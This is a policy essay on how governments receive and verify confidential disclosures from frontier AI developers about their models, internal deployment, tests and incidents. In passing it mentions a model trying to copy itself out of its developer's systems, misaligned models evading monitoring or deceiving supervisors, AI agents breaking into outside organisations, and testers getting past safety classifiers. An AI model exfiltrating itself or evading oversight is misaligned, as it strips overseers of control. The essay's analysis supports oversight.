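# Confidential disclosure by AI developers to governments, and how to check it

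## What developers tell governments in confidence, and what has to be checked

In confidential disclosure, AI developers give government bodies unpublished information about AI systems. This mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and ranges from access to unreleased models to reports of accidents. A developer is a company that trains such models, also called a lab. The recipient is the government body that gets the information, and a declaration is a developer's formal statement to a recipient about its models, tests, computing, internal use of AI or incidents. The law requires some declarations, and others are voluntary. In both cases, the recipient has to judge whether the account is true and whether it leaves out anything important.

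Suppose a developer gives a model to a government testing centre and says it is the most capable model the company has. Officials can learn a great deal about that model by testing it, but almost nothing about whether the company has a more capable one.

To verify the claim, the official would need a list of the company's models, including those still in training and those only employees use, and some reason to believe the list is complete. The official would also need to know whether "most capable" refers to writing software or to biology, and which tools and how much computing power per answer it assumes. Someone would then have to compare the models under equal conditions and confirm that the delivered files are those of the strongest one. Even then, the result would hold only for a particular date, because a developer can keep training a model after handing over a copy.

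Developers often have a better model than the one they deliver. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a 2026 paper, notes that a company's most capable systems typically run internally for weeks or months before release, and that some may never be released. In November 2026, the Axios journalist Mills (2026) reported on such models at Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. An official who read that story but had access only to the delivered model could not tell whether it was one of the models that worried the staff.

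### The recipients

In the United States, the main recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing centre with a budget of $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the science and technology ministry with about eight times CAISI's budget. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models. Its access has also depended on Washington. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had reversed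 that decision by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a report in the Telegraph.

Developers give the EU AI Office detailed reports on the models that pose the most serious risks when they place those models on the market. The Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, and New York's Department of Financial Services is to receive such summaries too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these European and state rules in detail.

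### What developers share, and why they do not publish it

Model access is the most direct kind of disclosure. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent institute, NIST, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do, not just what it refuses to do. Secrecy matters here because a version that refuses nothing would be useful to anyone with a harmful request.

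Test results include scores for skills such as hacking or AI research, and for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against the wishes of the people who run it. Developers publish many of these scores when they release a model, but scores for an unreleased model would show competitors how far ahead the company is. Training details are commercially sensitive too. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, give as examples how a company divides its computing power and which model descends from which. Either could reveal research strategy, or a new training run long before its product appears. They add that news of a large shift of computing power to internal use could also push rivals to speed up.

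Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Charnock and colleagues propose a scheme in which a useful account of it covers which tasks the models do, whether they work without human steering for seconds or for days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers publish some of this information. Anthropic, for example, has estimated its staff's average productivity gain from one model, Mythos Preview, at four times. A full account would show competitors how the company works, and might show everyone else that the models get little supervision.

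Security information describes how the company protects its models from theft and monitors them for bad behaviour. Publishing it would help thieves, and Charnock and colleagues add that it could also help a misaligned model evade the monitoring. Sharing it with a government can quickly lead to better safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests and answers. Government testers found ways around these filters, and the developers used the findings to strengthen them.

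Finally, incident reports describe failures, such as a model's attempt to copy itself out of the company's systems. A company may keep these reports from the public because it has not yet fixed the underlying weakness or because the failure is embarrassing.

Confidentiality removes only some of these reasons for silence. Trade secrets and descriptions of security systems are reasonably safe with a recipient that keeps them confidential. Embarrassment remains a reason to withhold information, because the company also wants to impress the recipient. Charnock and colleagues concede that private reporting can limit the damage to a company's public reputation but cannot stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate. Confidentiality therefore does least to encourage disclosure of unflattering facts, which are often the ones the recipient most needs. A duty to disclose could also make a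 company less eager to examine itself, since it cannot report what it never looked for. Charnock and colleagues raise this risk about public disclosure, but a weaker form of the incentive exists whenever the reader of a report has power over its author.

### Accuracy and completeness

A declaration is accurate if everything in it is true, which nuclear inspectors call correctness. It is complete if it contains everything it should. A developer that describes three models without error but leaves out a fourth has made an accurate but incomplete declaration. If it lists all four but gets one test score wrong, the declaration is complete but inaccurate.

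Whether a declaration is complete depends on what the developer had a duty to declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) counts nuclear material as undeclared only if the state had a duty to declare it. For AI, the limits of that duty are still unclear. The California and New York laws both refer to developers that use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper observe that neither law defines the word. Researchers also disagree about what an internal model is. Kwon and Casper mean systems that only the developer can use, while Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data, even if customers can use it too. A public chatbot that also writes the company's training code would be internal under the second definition but not the first. Until the recipient settles such questions, a developer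 can leave a system out and reasonably argue that it did not have to be declared.

### Four ways a declaration can fail

The simplest failure is a false statement, such as a developer declaring that its model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks when its own records show 45%. Repeating the measurement can catch this if the recipient has the model and the tasks. Comparing the declaration with the underlying records can also catch it, but that check is often unavailable. The California and New York laws require summaries but not the underlying evaluation data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for verifying the summaries.

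Detecting an omission requires a different kind of check. Suppose a developer lists three internal models and leaves out a fourth, which is helping to design its successor. Every test of the listed models will match the declaration. To find the fourth, the government needs evidence that the author of the declaration did not select, such as records of more computing than the three models would use, or an employee's mention of an unlisted model.

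A developer can also mislead by reporting only some of the facts. It might report the score its model reached in a brief attempt at each task, knowing that the model does far better with more time. Kwon and Casper describe a subtler case, in which a developer assesses an internal system in January, then retrains it a little every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be substantially more capable, but the developer sets its own criteria for what to report and has classed each change as too small to mention. Re-checking the reported facts will not expose these omissions, because the facts are correct. The recipient has to ask for every run of a test instead of the reported one, or choose the tasks, time limits and dates itself.

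The fourth failure is an honest error by a company that does not know its own facts. When METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report, its follow-up questions helped the company notice that its own people had miscommunicated about how its training methods might make the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) harder to monitor. Inventories are another likely source of error. Charnock and colleagues expect much of the cost of reporting on internal models to fall at the start, when a developer has to construct and reconcile a list of them, which suggests that some developers do not have such a list ready. A suitable check for honest error is to put the same question to both the people who did the work and those who wrote the declaration, and to ask how the company knows the answer. Penalties for lying and channels for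 whistleblowers help much less, because nobody inside the company thinks anything is wrong.

These failures can look alike from the outside. A recipient that finds a wrong score knows the declaration is unreliable, but does not yet know whether an executive inflated the score or an engineer copied it from the wrong file.

How much deliberate deception to expect is open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues grant that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. But they think the incentives to mislead are weak, because developers have to publish frameworks describing how they manage risk, and this record can be used against them later if their claims turn out to be wrong. The argument is decent for false statements. It is weaker for omissions, since the record can be used against a developer only after someone discovers what was left out, and it barely applies to honest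 errors.

### Why completeness is harder to check

An official who receives a developer's list of models can check its accuracy one claim at a time, by making a measurement that would come out differently if the claim were false. These tests cannot establish that the list is complete, because no number of successful tests on declared models shows that there are no others. The official can only search the places where an undeclared model would probably have left traces, and become more confident as those searches find nothing. How much confidence is justified depends on how good the searches were.

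*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division in its plan for checking rules on large-scale computing. Inspectors would verify that a party's declared uses of computing power are what the party says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. Nuclear inspection similarly gave reliable assurance about declared material but had only a limited ability to deal with undeclared material. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in the early 1990s made it urgent to fix this weakness (IAEA, 2003).

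Governments can more easily check what a developer tells them about a model that is on sale, because users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors measure it, regardless of what the developer discloses. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. Internal models are also hard to count, because a developer can split one into several variants for different jobs and keep changing each of them. Two honest people might therefore list different numbers of models.

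In the case of the delivered model, the official can ask the developer to state in writing that on a given date it had no more capable model anywhere in the company. This is useful because a false statement is easier to punish than a silent omission, and the request may prompt someone at the company to check. But the statement gives the official nothing to test. A right to demand documents is not enough by itself either, because, as Kwon and Casper argue, an official can use it only by knowing what to ask for and from whom. New York's law will require large developers to register with the state, so the state will know whom to ask, but the register will not show which models those developers are running.

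## Choosing the legal basis for disclosure

An official who wants a developer's written statement that it has no more capable model can get it under a voluntary agreement, under a law that requires developers to report, or by using a legal power to demand it. Under an agreement, the developer decides what to share and can usually stop sharing it. A reporting law sets the contents and timetable, so the official is entitled only to what the legislators thought to include. A power to demand information lets the official choose the questions and the deadline, but the official has to know that there is something to ask about.

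### Voluntary agreements in the United States

CAISI, the American testing centre, has relied on agreements with developers from the start. NIST's August 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the centre, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, to access the company's major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that the centre had renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary, and that the new agreements support tests in classified settings.

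The announcements do not define a "major" model, set a deadline for handing one over, or mention a penalty for a developer that stops sharing. In practice, the developer chooses which models to share and when. An official can ask for more, and a company that wants good relations with the Commerce Department will often agree, but the official has no remedy if it refuses. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also left out other frontier companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

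Agreements have an advantage over most statutes because nobody has to prove jurisdiction. A developer can show CAISI a model it has not released and may never release, and some have done so.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set out to make such access a standing procedure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Under the order, none of this can be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

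The procedure has two gaps that could leave disclosure incomplete. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the procedure could miss a model that excelled at AI research or biology but was mediocre at hacking. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, so the period never begins if a developer intends to keep a model inside the company. The developer could still offer access, but nothing in the order would prompt it to do so.

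The order does not penalize companies that decline to take part. However, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that these companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

The detailed terms are secret. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. At that time, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who may read it or whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does bar such sharing, a developer could refuse a request from UK AISI because of terms that UK officials cannot read.

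### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department took two models off the market by other means. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the company received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

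The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

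The legal basis was a notice that lets the department confidentially tell a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this fits. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specified countries but applied to foreign nationals in general. Export rules also treat the transfer of technology inside the United States, such as showing source code to a foreigner, as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only an answer, not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

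The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though an engineer can reconstruct its source code with enough work. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the department's position.

Two think tanks have argued that the voluntary scheme is a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "de facto involuntary" within the month. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* relies mainly on what OpenAI did next. On 26 June, the company limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this bad news. Reports emerged on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

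"Licensing in practice" fairly describes how those two releases went. The order's text counts against that description, and OpenAI did agree to a request, but it had just watched a competitor lose its best product and was hardly free to refuse. It is harder to say whether the phrase describes the next release, because no published rule commits the government to anything.

However, this arrangement is a much weaker source of information than real licensing. An applicant for a licence normally has to file specified documents, and the agency can reject an incomplete file. No published rule lists what a developer must disclose under this arrangement. The pressure does seem to have led Anthropic to offer more. On 30 June it committed to giving government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It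 also promised to notify officials of significant ways round the safeguards and to share its threat intelligence reports with them before publication. Some of this continued existing work, so it cannot all be attributed to the letter.

The pressure also works mainly on models that a company wants to sell, because the government cannot hold up the release of a model that will stay in the company. Export law could still restrict foreign employees who work with such a model. According to the Harvard essay, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. The department's legal position would therefore be stronger there, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

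Anthropic had worked with the US government and UK AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but that openness did not protect it. Another developer might conclude that it risks losing a product if it tells the government about a weakness. It might equally conclude that it should report the weakness first, because the government will hear of it from someone else, as happened here.

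### Duties to report

A reporting duty removes the developer's choice about whether to report. The United States briefly had one at federal level. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required reports on large training runs and obliged frontier developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Congress did not vote on either decision. The voluntary agreements of 2024 remained in place after the mandatory reports ended, so an official who had built a process around those reports would have had to rely on what the companies were willing to share.

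State legislatures have since passed laws that a president cannot revoke by signing an order. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Besides the confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, both laws require large developers to report incidents to the state within days. Developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

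The quarterly summary covers the developer's risk assessments, and neither law, as Kwon and Casper describe it, requires a list of models. The laws do require a developer to review its assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define that word. A developer could reasonably decide that a model still in limited trials doesn't need a review yet, and the summary might then omit that model.

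A state official can always ask follow-up questions, but neither law requires the developer to supply the evidence behind a summary.

Suppose a summary rates the risk from internal use as low because staff supervise the models closely. The official would want to know how many models there are and who supervises the ones that run overnight. On Kwon and Casper's reading, the developer can decide how fully to answer.

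The developer also keeps some control over timing, because it uses its own criteria to decide when a modified model requires a new disclosure. An official could ask to see how the developer applied those criteria in a recent case, which would reveal more than the criteria themselves, but the developer could again decline.

Illinois has added an outside check by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to do so. The bill became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028. If the terms of the audit give auditors access to internal records and staff, they could get answers to questions that a reader of quarterly summaries cannot insist on. Nobody can say how much the audits will add to what a state learns until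 the first ones take place.

### The EU's power to demand information

European law requires companies to disclose some information and also includes a power to demand information. Companies must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's guidance on the AI Act. Under the Act's code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, the AI Office also receives a detailed Model Report when such a model goes on the market. The report contains evaluation results and describes what the model can do. The company has to update it when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model gains new tools or more computing power per answer, but the company itself judges what is material.

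The AI Office receives much less information about a model that stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper find that the Office then mainly receives the company's Safety and Security Framework, which the code defines as a high-level description of its processes. The Office would learn how the company says it handles risky models in general, but little about the particular model its engineers are using.

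Article 91 of the Act lets the Office request more information from a company. The Office may first discuss its concerns with the company in a structured dialogue. If it then makes a formal request, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required and the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The company faces fines if it fails to respond or gives misleading answers. The Office can therefore require answers to follow-up questions, which the American state agencies cannot do.

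If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model. A formal alert about serious risks from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can also trigger an evaluation. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considers access the most significant part of this power. The Office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use it) or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can then require safety measures or have the model withdrawn.

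The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests under them on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information", according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the first requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

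The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. It had already judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). This is the best evidence so far of what a power to demand information adds, because an official at CAISI with the same documents could only have requested more voluntary disclosure. The companies' answers are not public, so outsiders cannot judge their quality.

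Reports on the Office's first months describe requests for information but no Article 92 evaluation. This fits the Commission's stated preference for what it calls technical compliance dialogues, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Staffing may also limit the Office. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and the Office can make only limited use of its right to demand documents if it has too few people to read them.

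### The circularity problem

An agency normally establishes that a company falls within its jurisdiction, then compels the company to disclose information, judges whether it has complied and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment breaks this sequence at the first step. Jurisdiction can depend on how much computing went into a model, what it can do and how employees use it. The agency cannot compel a company to reveal these facts until it has shown that it has jurisdiction.

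They illustrate this with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Energy Department request code, training data and model weights from developers. This power goes further than the right to information in either state law, but the department could use it only against companies it knew to be covered. The bill would also bar developers that had not complied from deploying a model, but it defines deployment as release outside the company. A developer could therefore break the law for years with an internal model, and nobody would notice unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

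The argument is strongest for little-known companies. Officials can tell without a secret document that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, but not which models they have. Who is covered and what they are running are therefore separate questions, and a law can settle one without settling the other.

New York uses registration to identify large developers. They must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. California has no such register, so its officials have to identify the companies themselves.

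A well-known lab could register properly while running a model it has told nobody about. The state would then receive a formal filing from a company it could already have named, but learn nothing about the hidden model.

The duty to register is more useful for an obscure company, such as the AI arm of a large trading firm that trains a frontier model only for its own use. Such a model has no outside customers who could mention it. But the firm's lawyers would have to decide whether to register, and if they wrongly decided not to, the state could later prove the breach without having to show that the model was dangerous. The register still depends on firms coming forward, so the state cannot assume that its list of developers is complete, just as it cannot assume that a developer's list of models is.

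The New York law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A firm that trained and used its model entirely in Texas could lawfully stay off the register.

The EU's notification duty goes further, because it concerns a particular model and applies while the company is still developing it. Its weakness is that the Act may not cover a model that never reaches the market. The Act's article on scope mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper think that most internal models are nevertheless covered, because an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as placed on the market once the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. That reading is plausible but untested. The autumn's requests have already led to a similar dispute among legal experts over whether the Act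 applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

A better duty would be triggered by something every company can measure and would require a list of models along with the company's name. Kwon and Casper suggest, as one possible trigger, the total computing power a company has used to run a model internally. They warn that such thresholds may not track risk, and that asking instead whether the company relies on a model for important work would track it better but depend on the company's own account. For the narrow purpose of getting models onto a list, the crude threshold looks preferable, because including a harmless model only adds a line to the list.

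### Using the bases together

Officials rarely choose the law they work under, but they can often choose which legal basis to use for a particular question. A CAISI official could ask that the next version of an agreement define "major" models, include unreleased ones, and require a dated list every quarter. A California official could follow up on a company's quarterly summary with questions and record which ones the company declined to answer. Legislators could use that record later if they decided the agency needed a stronger power. The AI Office can try dialogue first and use Article 91 when an answer is vague.

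Separate recipients may also be able to compare the reports they receive, if their secrecy terms allow it. California's law allows the state to pass reports to the federal government, and New York's allows its office to share them with other government bodies. If a developer described its internal use differently to each recipient, they could detect the inconsistency by comparing reports, but not from either report alone.

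In early December 2026 the main arrangements stood as follows.

| Basis | Who decides what the recipient gets | When | Can the developer stop? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Developer, by agreement | Before and after release | Yes; no announced penalty | Active |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer offers; the NSA decides which models count | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes on paper; harder since the June export controls | Framework reportedly finished, unpublished in October |
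| 2023 executive order | Government, by order | On large training runs and safety tests | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Statute; developer writes the summary | Quarterly | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Statute; developer writes the summary and registers | Quarterly; registration every two years | No | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute; independent auditor checks | Annual audits | No | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |
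| EU Model Reports | Code of practice; developer writes the report | At market placement and after material changes | It can decline to sign the code, but the Act still applies | Active |
| EU Article 91 | AI Office | By the deadline in the request | No | In force since August 2026; used |
| EU Article 92 | AI Office | After insufficient answers or an expert alert | No | In force since August 2026; no reported use |

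## Agreeing what stays secret and what may be published

Before a developer answers an official's question, its lawyers want to know who else might read the answer. The developer will answer more fully if good secrecy terms are in place. But if those terms keep the whole exchange secret, nobody outside it can tell whether the official asked the right questions or acted on the answers.

### What each side fears

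Developers' most obvious worry is that details of how they train their models could reach a competitor through a careless email, an official who later takes a job in the industry, or a records request filed by the competitor. Theft of a model's weights would do more damage, because the developer could not get the copies back. As Wilson Sonsini notes, the June executive order would give the federal government copies of frontier models before release. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

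A less obvious worry is that plaintiffs could use a developer's disclosures against it in court. Suppose a developer's engineers write a memo admitting that a safeguard fails one time in fifty, and the company gives the memo to a regulator. A year later, someone harmed by the model sues and asks for everything the company told the government. The frank admission that helped the regulator would also help the plaintiff. A lawyer who foresees this will advise the engineers to write less down, and the regulator will get a less complete record.

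Governments also have reasons to keep some information secret. A developer can train a model to pass a test it has read, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack would help attackers.

The public has the opposite fear, that nobody will be able to examine the review. If an agency announces only that it has reviewed a model, readers cannot tell whether it did a month of hard testing or a brief, superficial check, or whether it cleared the model because of the evidence or because the company has friends in government.

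### Exemptions from public-records laws

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Before that, companies generally had to show that release would cause them substantial competitive harm.

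A developer should therefore mark its documents and get the promise in writing. The Trade Secrets Act also protects the developer by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose such material without legal authority. Test results are a harder case. If CAISI runs its own test on a developer's model, the government produced the score, so Exemption 4 may not cover it unless it reveals information that came from the company. The two sides should agree on the status of test results before testing starts.

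Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The deletion rule could hamper verification, because officials can't compare this year's declaration with last year's if they have deleted last year's. The AI Office could avoid this problem by naming comparison over time as a purpose when it first requests the data. Article 78 also allows authorities to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements.

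California's SB 53 exempts all incident reports, employees' reports and quarterly risk summaries from the state's public-records law, so nobody has to argue over whether a particular passage is a trade secret. But harmless or merely embarrassing passages stay hidden too. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, but the law provides for no equivalent report on the quarterly summaries.

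None of these exemptions protects the engineers' memo in a lawsuit. A plaintiff doesn't need a records request, because a court can order the company to produce its copy.

### Privilege in bank supervision

American bank supervisors solved much of this problem by statute. Examination reports, ratings and related correspondence are confidential supervisory information, which has its own FOIA exemption. This information belongs to the agency, even when the bank holds a copy, so a bank generally cannot publish its own rating, even a good one. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from advertising that the government had tested its model and found nothing wrong.

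Banks also have legal advice to protect. Attorney-client privilege keeps such advice out of court, but a client normally loses the privilege by showing the advice to an outsider. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did so in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even though the government had agreed to keep the documents confidential. A promise of confidentiality from CAISI would therefore protect privilege less reliably than a statute would.

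Congress gave banks that statute in 2006. Under it, a bank that hands privileged material to its supervisor in the course of supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it left the bureau off the list of supervisors the rule covered. It added the bureau in 2012, after banks had worried about handing over privileged documents.

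For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which preserves privilege when a company shares cyber threat indicators or defensive measures with the federal government. This might cover a report on a software vulnerability, but probably not a memo about a model that deceives its supervisors. The protection is also temporary. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it twice for short periods.

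Without a better statute, an official can ask for logs, scores and dates instead of legal analysis. Privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts. The official loses little by forgoing the legal analysis, because the job is to check the facts.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms inspectors sometimes have to search buildings that hold secrets unrelated to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspected state has to let the inspectors in, but it can limit what they see. It may remove papers from offices, shroud equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether particular listed chemicals are present. It may also limit the number of buildings the inspectors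 enter, but the inspectors choose which ones.

In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud or let one inspector look into a room from the doorway.

An official could use the same bargain to check a developer's list of internal models. The company would show the date, size and responsible team of every large training run, but hide the data and methods. The official would pick five runs at random and see enough about each to confirm which model it produced. If the company wanted to keep the details of one of the five secret, it would have to find another way to show that the run had not produced an undeclared model.

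That last step is harder with software than with chemicals. An inspector can look through a doorway and see that a room is too small for a reactor, but can't establish anything by looking at an encrypted folder. The secrets are also harder to separate from the subject of the inspection. A chemical plant's manufacturing recipe may have no bearing on whether the plant makes nerve agent, but an AI developer's training method may be the reason its model is difficult to control. Managed access therefore works better for checking how many models exist and when the company trained them than for finding out why a model behaves as it does.

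The treaty's version has had little real use either. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the evidence that shrouding works comes mainly from exercises.

### What careful handling looks like

METR handles the same kinds of secrets as a government testing centre. Its published policy sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Staff put the level at the front of channel and document names so that nobody has to remember it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both speakers know which model it is. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see what it writes.

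New employees practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations. The policy also lists easy mistakes, including giving an event a revealing name that appears on a meeting-room display, betting on a public prediction market, and confirming that METR does not have access to a model. If staff deny access whenever they lack it, a refusal to comment implies that METR has access.

Two incidents soon strained these arrangements. METR (2026) recounts that in March a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal server, through an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app disabled the login without warning. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key (the credential for using a developer's models) and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its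 evaluations normally use a great deal of computing and the developer had provided the credits free. Separating sensitive access from ordinary work limited the damage, because the key gave access only to public models.

In May, hackers probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords, possibly to get access to frontier models. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it included some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything.

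Codenames and silos could not protect material that someone had put in the wrong database. A government recipient should expect similar mistakes and more determined attackers. METR places training methods, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data, and a developer's declaration may consist almost entirely of such information. Often the safest option is for the government not to hold the material. An official can read a training log on the developer's premises, write down the result and leave the log there, although this makes the evidence harder to recheck if the developer's account later changes.

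METR showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publishing it and made small wording changes in response. It disclosed this in the account, so readers can take it into consideration.

### The unpublished American framework

Executive Order 14409 classified only the benchmark for covered models, not the framework for working with developers. The order's Federal Register text makes government access to models subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was supposed to spell these out. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, adding that the government did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified. The next day, officials went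 through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

Some of the terms leaked. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. These rules are sensible and much like METR's. They would also reassure a developer deciding whether to take part, so keeping them secret is odd. Industry figures told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer, because they knew too little about the process.

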